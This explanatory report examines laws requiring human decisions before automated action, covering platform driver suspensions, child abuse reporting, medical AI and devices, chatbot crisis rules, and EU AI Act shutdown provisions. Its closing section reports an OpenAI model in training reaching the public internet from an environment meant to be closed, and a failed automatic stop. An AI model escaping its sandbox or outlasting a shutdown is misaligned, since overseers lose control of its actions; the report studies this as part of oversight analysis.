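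The directive sets no standard of proof, so the employee can suspend the driver because the report is credible and leave colleagues to investigate the next day. If software helped with the decision, the platform must give the driver written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The driver can then request a review, but someone wrongly accused may wait up to two weeks for a reply.

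A manager might try to avoid the night shift by leaving a standing instruction to suspend every driver whom a passenger reports for assault. This probably wouldn't satisfy Article 10(5), just as rules set in advance don't count as human involvement under the GDPR.

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If reports of assault were also true about half the time, the earlier formula for interim holds would favour suspending the driver for the night, because losing a night's earnings is a small harm compared with a second assault. The survey covered deactivations of all kinds, so the share of assault reports that are true may be very different.

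### An account used by somebody else

Some registered drivers rent their accounts to people who couldn't register. The European Union mentions undocumented migrants and minors in recital 59, and calls reliable identity checks "key". Passengers risk being driven by someone who has passed none of the platform's checks.

Platforms often ask the driver for a selfie and compare it with the photo on file to check that the person at the wheel is the registered driver. The directive allows this comparison if other law does, but Article 7 bans searching for a worker's face in a database of many people. Software therefore can't search a gallery of banned drivers to find out who the person is.

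The law is less clear about what the software may do when the selfie doesn't match. Refusing to open the app looks like a restriction on access to the account, which only a person may impose. But a login check may not be a decision about the worker at all, just as asking for a password isn't a suspension. The refusal limits the registered driver's ability to work if the software has rejected that driver by mistake, but hardly does so if an impostor is holding the phone. The software can't distinguish these cases, so whether an automatic refusal is lawful could depend on a fact that nobody has established yet.

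A cautious platform could let the software ask for a second selfie or a code, and send the case to an employee if the driver fails that check too. An honest driver whose first selfie failed because of bad light would usually pass within a minute. An impostor would be delayed but could keep driving until the employee acted, unless the platform made passing the check a condition of logging in.

If the refusal has serious effects, the GDPR adds another obstacle by setting stricter conditions for special category data such as face scans. The platform needs either the worker's consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Recital 39 of the directive says platforms shouldn't rely on workers' consent, so that leaves only such a law, which a member state may not have passed.

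Face checks sometimes fail to recognize the real account holder. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost his Uber Eats account after the app's face checks repeatedly failed to verify him. The Equality and Human Rights Commission supported his case, and Uber paid him a settlement in 2024.

### The Uber cases

The main European court rulings on automatic deactivation come from Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two employees then made the decision. Its internal protocols required those employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

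The drivers lost at first in the lower court, which rejected their claim that Uber had suspended them without meaningful human oversight. Uber welcomed the ruling as confirmation that its processes involved people, LatestLaws reported.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. A team in Kraków had done the reviews, but Uber hadn't shown that these were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

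The court also refused to let Uber withhold all information about its automated decisions as a trade secret. In October 2023, it found that Uber had failed to comply with its order and set a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

Interviewing a driver before removing them permanently is reasonable, but doing so before a temporary block at 2:00 a.m. could take up all the time available to act. Courts and regulators have disagreed about whether short blocks need a person. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that an automatic temporary block after a fraud signal fell outside the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, because it had no lasting effect on the driver. The outcome of the 2023 appeal depended on the permanent deactivations.

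The Dutch regulator, which fined Uber €825 million in August 2026, took the opposite view. It counted temporary blocks as decisions with significant effects, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said a human should "first" have reviewed the decisions. She was therefore demanding human approval before even a temporary block.

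Uber said its fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). If that is right, some of the suspensions the regulator punished were close to interim holds. But Uber also deactivated drivers automatically for low customer ratings, sometimes permanently, and a low rating seldom signals a danger that can't wait for a person to decide. The fine covers conduct between 2018 and 2022, which Uber has since stopped. Uber's appeal may settle how long a block must last before the GDPR's ban applies, but this matters less for platform workers because Article 10(5) of the directive applies to blocks of any length.

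### Faster suspensions in Seattle and Australia

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance has applied since January 2025. It covers delivery and other app-based work but not ride-hailing, which Washington State regulates. A company must normally give a worker 14 days' notice before deactivating them.

Under the ordinance, a suspension of less than 48 hours doesn't count as a deactivation if its cause has nothing to do with the worker's own actions or behaviour and the company clearly explains it at the time. This exception lets a company shut down its app for maintenance or during an outage. It doesn't cover suspending a courier whom a customer has accused of assault, even for an hour, because the accusation is about the courier's behaviour.

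The ordinance treats assault as egregious misconduct, which covers behaviour that endangers somebody's physical safety, intentionally causes economic harm, or threatens, harasses or abuses people. A company may deactivate a worker for it immediately, without the 14 days' notice and before completing an investigation. The investigation may take no more than ten days, except in extraordinary circumstances. The worker can challenge the result, and somebody with authority to reinstate the worker must certify the company's answer.

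Renting out an account is harder to classify in Seattle. It may qualify as egregious misconduct if it amounts to fraud or endangers a customer, but a courier who lets a cousin finish one delivery may not have committed fraud or endangered anyone.

Australia has protected platform workers against unfair deactivation since 26 February 2025, generally once they have worked regularly through a platform for six months. Under its Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, companies should warn workers, hear their response and let them deal with a human representative. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, found deactivations unfair in both 2025 and 2026. These findings show that platforms still remove people without good reason or a fair process, though contested cases don't show how often.

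Under the Australian law, a suspension of up to seven business days isn't unfair if the platform reasonably believes that it is necessary to protect somebody's health or safety, or that the worker has acted fraudulently. This is close to an interim hold, and it would cover both the reported assault and most rented accounts.

| Law | Suspension right after an assault report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
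| EU Platform Work Directive | Allowed if a person decides | Written reasons, and a reply within two weeks if the worker requests a review |
| Seattle ordinance | Allowed before the investigation is complete | Investigation within ten days, except in extraordinary circumstances, and a right to challenge |
| Australian law | Allowed for up to seven business days on reasonable safety grounds | A longer suspension can go before the tribunal |

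The EU rule protects a passenger at 2:00 a.m. as well as the other rules do if an employee is on duty to apply it. It also prevents a machine from starting a driver's suspension, but it doesn't limit how long the suspension may last once a person has approved it. An employee could spend a minute approving a suspension that lasts for months unless the driver asks for a review.

### When nobody has viewed the file

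Online platforms also report users to the authorities, most often for sharing sexual abuse images of children. US law requires companies that know of such material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require them to search for it or to have a person look at a file before reporting it.

Much of the detection relies on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Identical copies of a file produce the same hash, so a company can compare the hash of every uploaded picture with a list of hashes of known abuse images and report a match within seconds.

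The delay comes afterwards, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant before the government searches somebody's private files. Under a rule the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officers without a warrant may repeat a search that a private party has already carried out but may not go beyond it. An officer can therefore usually open a picture that a company's employee has already opened. But if the company only used software to compare the hashes, the officer may learn more by opening the picture than the company did, and so may need a warrant.

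In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images. No Google employee had opened Wilson's files, although one had previously viewed identical pictures. An officer opened the attachments without a warrant, and the federal appeals court for the western states held the search unlawful. Two other federal appeals courts had accepted similar searches in 2018 and 2020, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what the picture contains. In 2024, another appeals court agreed with the *Wilson* court about the search but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. An investigator who doesn't want to risk losing a conviction will therefore often get a warrant.

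NCMEC's analysts also generally don't open files that nobody at the company has viewed, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC is a government body or acts as the government's agent. Police may search without a warrant when somebody is in immediate danger, but it is hard to know that a child is in danger without seeing the picture.

Shelby Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory studied the effects in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), interviewing 66 people from technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and other organisations. Officers told them they received far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to pick out the urgent ones. Many reports lacked basic information, and companies often didn't indicate whether a person had viewed the file. Without that indication,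 NCMEC couldn't open the file and police needed a warrant. The researchers cite estimates that roughly 5 to 8 percent of US reports lead to an arrest. They don't attribute that figure to warrants alone, and interviews can't establish how many children the delay harmed.

Human review can speed up protection when a platform reports suspected child abuse material, because a moderator who spends ten seconds viewing a file may save an investigator the days it takes to get a warrant. NCMEC received about 105 million files in 2023. At ten seconds each, viewing them all would take around 290,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 full-time employees. Companies could afford that between them. The more serious problem is that these employees would spend their working days looking at child abuse.

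Congress can't easily solve this by ordering companies to view every file. Grossman and colleagues explain that if the government directs a company's search, courts may treat the company as a government agent, and the search would then need a warrant. NCMEC is therefore careful about what it tells companies to do. In 2024, Congress reduced one risk of delay by requiring companies to preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so evidence is less likely to be deleted while police wait.

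### Human confirmation in the EU

The EU's Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exemption from the rules on confidential communications, allowed messaging and email services to scan for child sexual abuse. They could report known images automatically, but they needed "prior human confirmation" to report a newly detected image or a conversation that looked like an adult grooming a child.

This distinction reflects the quality of the evidence. A hash match with a confirmed image is rarely wrong, while software that classifies a new image can only estimate what it shows. New images may also be the most urgent, because they can show ongoing abuse. A company needed human confirmation to report a user but not to block the account, so it could stop the user from sending more material while an employee reviewed the case, as long as the GDPR allowed the block.

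Human confirmation doesn't catch every mistake. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the pictures. The company, which has people review such material, then reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his email, contacts and family photos. A reviewer who sees only the pictures may not know they were taken for a doctor.

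Legislators extended the temporary rules once, until 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028. The confirmation requirement applies today only if a further extension has taken effect. If the rules expire, messaging services also lose the exemption that lets them scan private messages, so they still couldn't report new images automatically.

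## Do human-decision rules in medicine cost patients anything?

Some human-decision rules in medicine harm patients. The best evidence comes from cardiac arrest, where every minute without an electric shock makes survival less likely. Many countries once let only medical professionals give that shock, and relaxing those laws very probably saved lives. Rules that a doctor must read every scan, or that only a doctor may refuse an insurance request, seem to do much less harm, partly because those decisions can usually take days or weeks instead of minutes.

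### Who may interpret a scan

US federal law requires mammograms (breast X-rays) to "be interpreted by a physician", who must also sign the report, according to govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Quality standards*, a physician new to reading mammograms generally needs 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 examinations read under supervision, and must then read at least 960 every two years. Software can point out suspicious areas but can't issue the result.

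The UK rules cover every medical image made with ionising radiation, including X-rays and CT scans. Under the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, software may support the interpretation "but cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* gives developers the same guidance. The rules don't apply to MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. Whether a person must read an image therefore depends on how it was made, which has little to do with how well software can read it.

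EU law is less explicit. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) puts every medical exposure under the "clinical responsibility" of a practitioner, and that responsibility includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. A doctor could perhaps carry it by setting the software's limits and auditing its results, without opening each image. The company Oxipit sells EU-certified software that reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. Oxipit concedes in its *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that UK rules permit this only under certain conditions, such as a radiologist signing off the report.

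None of these rules stops software from changing the order in which doctors read images. Researchers at two California universities found that moving the highest-risk women to the front of the queue shortened their wait for further imaging and biopsies, according to ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026). *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (2025) also concludes that AI triage can speed up care for women who need more tests.

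### What the breast screening trials measured

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard-reading group. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

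Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12 percent lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

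In both groups, at least one radiologist read each examination, so the trial doesn't test whether requiring a radiologist harms patients. It is better evidence against requiring two radiologists per examination.

A Spanish trial came closer to testing the requirement itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) put 31,301 women's examinations through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, AI cleared the low-risk examinations without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI procedure needed 63.6 percent fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8 percent more women for further tests, which exceeded the increase the researchers had set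 as acceptable.

The 54 cancers that the AI procedure found and the standard readers missed were all in examinations that radiologists had read with the software's help, so these extra detections didn't come from removing people. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations by itself and that the standard readers caught cancers in 11 of them.

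Requiring two people to read the low-risk examinations as well would have added 39,834 readings and found at most 11 more cancers, or about one per 3,600 readings. Standard reading in the same trial found one cancer per 316 readings. If radiologists are scarce, the requirement could therefore harm patients by keeping radiologists from more useful work. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30 percent and gives a forecast of 40 percent by 2028.

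That harm to patients is an inference, because the trial didn't examine what radiologists would do with the time they saved. AI may also save less time than the trials suggest. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 56 percent of UK radiology departments report that AI has had no effect on their workload, and 37 percent that it has increased it.

Hospitals could save much of the time without changing the law. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study, modelled procedures in which one person reads the low-risk examinations and software acts as the second reader. These procedures cut the workload by 37 to 44 percent, and the version that saved 37 percent still found every cancer that routine reading had found.

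*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared software with individual human readers on examinations of about 116,000 women from five UK screening services. The software alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5 percent of women instead of 5.5 percent.

An older Danish study of 249,402 screenings, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, shows why a human reader can still add something. When the software was set to match the first readers' sensitivity, the software and the first readers each found about 1,290 cancers, but not the same ones. The software caught 126 of the cancers that doctors diagnosed only after the screening, while the first readers caught 39, but it missed more of the cancers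 that the screening had detected than they did.

Accuracy also varies between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists "has not been produced". The Spanish trial has since added evidence for letting AI clear low-risk examinations, but only from one screening unit and one AI product.

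A ban on autonomous reading makes such evidence harder to collect, although researchers can test software alongside human readers, as they did in Spain. In September 2026, a UK commission proposed that new medical AI work under close supervision before receiving fuller authorisation (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government has promised a formal response. The commission also found that public support for medical AI depends on meaningful human oversight, so better accuracy alone may not settle whether to allow autonomous reading.

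### Insurance software that may approve but not refuse

US health insurers often require doctors to get permission before treating a patient. The main danger to the patient is a refusal or a long wait, so some states restrict software only from making decisions that go against the patient. California's SB 1120 bars software from making decisions that "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict automated refusals.

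Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day. Its software approves 800 at once, and clinicians take two days to decide each of the other 200, so patients wait a total of 400 days. If the law required a clinician to make the approvals too, the total would be at least 2,000 days, and probably much more, because the clinicians would have five times as many cases.

Letting software refuse the 200 requests immediately would hardly help those patients. They would learn of the refusal sooner but would not be treated any sooner, and an appeal could easily take longer than two days. California also limits how long the clinician can take, generally to five business days, or 72 hours for an urgent request.

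SB 1120 lets only a clinician make a "determination of medical necessity", and an approval could count as one. An insurer that read the statute this way would make patients wait for approvals too. But the statute bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, which supports the narrower reading that software may approve it.

People also refuse requests wrongly. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 13 percent of the requests refused by a sample of private Medicare plans had met Medicare's coverage rules. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated process. Cigna said the process applied to bills after treatment and so didn't deny anybody care. SB 1120 addresses cursory reviews by requiring the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and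 circumstances.

A law that restricts only refusals will let some mistaken approvals through. Usually the insurer just pays for an unnecessary test, but some treatments are dangerous. SB 1120's ban on automated delay probably doesn't stop software from holding a prescription for an opioid dose that could kill the patient, because the hold would be about safety instead of medical necessity. A pharmacist can often resolve the safety question within minutes.

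These laws also can't prevent delay when an insurer starts reviewing treatments that previously needed no permission. In January 2026, Medicare began piloting such reviews in six states, using AI to screen requests for certain procedures. Only clinicians may refuse a request, but patients whose requests go to a clinician wait longer than they would have without the pilot.

### Devices that act alone

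An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone's approval. It monitors the heart continuously and usually responds within seconds if it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. The patient may already be unconscious, so waiting for consent or a doctor would defeat the device's purpose. A cardiologist sets its limits in advance and reviews its record later. In a 2002 trial of 1,232 patients with damaged hearts, 14.2 percent of those with a defibrillator died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8 percent of those without one (Moss et al., 2002).

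Patients did better when their devices were set to treat fast heart rates less readily. In a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, Moss and colleagues compared the usual settings, which treated a heart rate of 170 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, with two alternatives. One ignored rates below 200, and the other waited 60 seconds at rates between 170 and 199 to give the heart time to recover by itself. About 20 percent of patients with the usual settings received treatment they didn't need, compared with 4 or 5 percent in the other groups. Deaths were also lower in the group whose devices ignored rates below 200, at 3 percent compared with 7 percent under the usual settings. The new settings reduced unnecessary treatment without making the device wait for a person's decision.

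Some insulin pumps can temporarily stop delivering insulin without a person's approval. In a 2013 trial of 247 people with type 1 diabetes, Bergenstal and colleagues tested a pump that did this for up to two hours when the wearer's blood sugar fell too low and the wearer didn't respond to the alarm. The wearer could restart it at any time. Episodes of low blood sugar at night were about 32 percent less frequent than with a pump that only sounded an alarm. A rule requiring a person to approve each pause first would have removed this protection for anyone who slept through the alarm.

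Newer pumps also increase the dose automatically, which is riskier because insulin can't be taken back once delivered. In a six-month trial of 168 people (Brown et al., 2019), those using such a system increased their time in the target blood sugar range from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. Both results support careful testing and preset limits more than they support requiring a person to approve each dose.

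### When only professionals could use a defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind found in airports and offices, analyses the heart's rhythm and permits a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. On most models a bystander must then press a button to give the shock, and can choose not to.

For decades, many jurisdictions treated defibrillation as a medical act. Until April 2003, Japanese ambulance technicians needed a doctor's instruction before giving a shock. Japan let the public use automated external defibrillators from July 2004. US states began allowing bystanders to use defibrillators in the 1990s, and by 2001 all 50 had laws or regulations encouraging public use, usually with some protection against lawsuits.

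Even short delays in treating cardiac arrest greatly reduce survival. Using 1,667 cases from King County, Washington, Larsen and colleagues (1993) estimated that 67 percent of patients would survive if every treatment began immediately. Survival fell by about 5.5 percentage points for each minute without any treatment, including chest compressions.

| Minutes without treatment | Estimated survival |
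|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 3 | about 51% |
| 5 | about 40% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 12% |

Casinos offered a good test of what trained non-medical staff could do, because cameras often recorded the moment of collapse. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied 105 people with shockable heart rhythms whom casino security officers treated with AEDs. Among those whose collapse was witnessed, 74 percent survived if they received the first shock within three minutes, and 49 percent if it came later. Paramedics took almost ten minutes on average to arrive.

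A randomised trial makes it harder to attribute the benefit to differences between patients. In 2004, Hallstrom and colleagues reported on 993 community sites where volunteers had learned either chest compressions alone or both chest compressions and how to use an AED. At the sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 people in cardiac arrest survived, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks.

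Evidence from Japan suggests, though less conclusively, that the benefit also occurs outside trials. Kitamura and colleagues (2010) studied witnessed cardiac arrests with a shockable rhythm from 2005 to 2007. About 32 percent of the people whom bystanders shocked were alive a month later with little or no brain damage, compared with 14 percent of all patients in the study. People who collapse near an AED may have better chances anyway, because help tends to be closer in public places.

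In medicine, the old restrictions on defibrillation come closest to a case where the harm from requiring a human decision has been measured. They reserved the decision to shock a patient for professionals who often couldn't arrive in time, even though a machine could make the difficult part of that decision. However, the trials measured the benefit of AEDs and trained volunteers, not of changing the law, which would have achieved little if nobody had bought the devices.

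### Laws on AI and mental health crises

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

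Suppose a therapist's messaging service scans what clients write at night and wakes an on-call colleague when somebody seems suicidal. An intention to die is plausibly a mental state, so the Act as passed may prohibit the alert itself. That would go further than most human-decision mandates, which allow monitoring and restrict only what happens next. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but not emergencies. A regulator could read the ban more narrowly and allow software to pass on a message such as "I've taken the pills", because it describes an action rather than a feeling.

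The Act is less of an obstacle for a general chatbot. A company may not offer therapy through AI in Illinois, but showing a crisis line's number hardly counts as therapy. A long, comforting conversation might, so a cautious company might make its chatbot give the number and end the conversation. It is unclear whether that would help or harm the user.

Other states require automatic detection. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to such services. Neither state requires the software to wait for a person before responding.

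In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that would combine automatic and human responses. If software detected a serious risk to a user's life or health, it would have to reassure the user and offer ways to get professional help. If the user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The consultation draft is not binding, but it shows how a rule could require a human to take over while still letting software detect the crisis and send the first reply without delay.

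Finding enough people to take over would be harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them a half-hour conversation with a human would take about 15,000 full-time staff. The draft set no deadline for the takeover and didn't expressly require the chatbot to stop while the user waited. A company that stopped it anyway, to be safe, could leave somebody in crisis with no reply.

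## Do human-oversight laws prevent the automatic shutdown of an AI system?

The EU's AI Act lets companies shut down an AI system automatically. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't require that only people can stop it. The main restriction applies to face recognition and similar technology, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act may also have an indirect drawback, because AI that protects a gas or water network can itself count as high-risk, which gives its maker many additional duties.

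### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the text on activeMind.legal.

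A gas company might use a trained model to control the pressure in its pipes. The Act allows a separate program to disconnect the model as soon as its commands leave a preset range, as long as an operator can disconnect it too. Other parts of the Act encourage automatic shutdowns like this. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans as a way to make a high-risk system robust, and recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when certain anomalies appear.

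Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads Article 14 as requiring an ability to override the system, not a person's presence. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, so some systems may still need somebody on duty. Having someone on duty costs money but doesn't delay an automatic stop. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily tell whether that person could really step in.

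The safe-state requirement matters most when the AI is itself a protective system. Stopping a leak detector leaves the pipe unmonitored, and stopping the software that ventilates a tunnel could suffocate the people inside. The designer has to decide in advance what happens to the valve or the fan when the AI stops, and may need to hand control to a simpler device.

An overseer could also wrongly reopen a valve that the model had correctly closed. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could arguably make the overseer run a pressure test before reopening the valve.

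### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) does require prior approval for acting on the results of remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover face unlock on a phone, which only checks whether the user is who they claim to be.

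According to recital 73, as published on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators added the second person because a wrong match can have serious consequences, but they also wanted to limit the burden. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator.

Suppose a concert hall's cameras match a visitor with somebody who attacked the staff last year, and other law allows the hall to use the system. The match can't automatically lock the doors. If each of the two reviewers needs 30 seconds, the check takes 30 seconds when they work at the same time and a minute when they work one after the other. Keeping two people available at all hours takes more than eight full-time employees, although small venues could share a second reviewer.

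The hall can still respond immediately to other signs of danger. Article 14(5) doesn't stop software from locking the doors when it detects a knife or a person climbing over a fence, because that software doesn't identify anybody. The delay matters mainly when a person's identity is the only warning.

Under *Article 14*, authorities may skip the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum only where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. A police officer therefore can't waive it just because a case is urgent. The exception doesn't cover private security companies.

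The Act treats urgency differently when police want to use live face recognition in public places. Article 5 bans this except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing an imminent threat to life, and normally requires authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, police must stop at once and delete the results. Legislators could have written a similar exception for the two-person check.

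### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover high-risk uses such as biometrics from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The new date is 2 December 2027 for AI with one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls stand-alone systems. These uses include biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Before the relevant date, Article 14 can cause delay only if companies change their systems to prepare for it.

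### Protective AI as a safety component

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

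The provider then has to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A company probably can't avoid these duties by building a system that only raises alerts, since the recital's examples include monitoring water pressure.

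Recital 55 excludes components that providers intend solely for cybersecurity. Software that cuts an intruder off from a power company's control network is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties, which is helpful because an intrusion may leave only seconds to respond. But a sudden drop in pressure may be the first sign of either a leak or an attack, and a model that watches for both may lose the exclusion because it isn't intended solely for cybersecurity.

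The following classifications are inferences from the Act's text and recitals.

| Protective system in a gas network | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pressure limit that closes a valve | Probably not | Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules people have written |
| A trained model that detects leaks and closes a valve | Probably | It directly protects people and property |
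| The same model, if it only alerts an operator | Probably | Monitoring can be a safety function too |
| A model that only blocks network intruders | No | Recital 55 excludes it |
| One model that detects both leaks and intruders | Probably | Cybersecurity isn't its only purpose |

A company can avoid the paperwork by keeping the fixed pressure limit instead of using the trained model. That would reduce safety if the model could detect a slow leak long before the pressure reached the limit. But the duties also have a safety benefit, because a badly tested model could close gas valves on a freezing night and leave thousands of homes without heating.

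In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A small supplier with few customers might not be able to afford this, though a gas company easily could. The forecasts are based on an early draft of the Act and don't include an estimate of how many protective systems companies would delay or abandon.

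Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Existing leak detectors can therefore keep working, but their makers have a reason to delay a major upgrade, even one that would catch more leaks.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer, the draft makes clear that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't overturn its output. A gas company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk duties by making an operator click "approve" before every valve closes. Without this rule, the Act might encourage companies to add approval steps that delay a shutdown without protecting anyone.

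### How fast AI companies stop their own models

AI developers sometimes need to stop a model during training or testing. Article 14 won't govern most of this work even after 2027, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. The developers' experience still gives some evidence about which part of a shutdown takes longest.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet from an environment that should have been closed and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

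A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a procedure for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the opposite of requiring approval before a shutdown, because the activity stops in case of doubt. If the September alert belonged to this category, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

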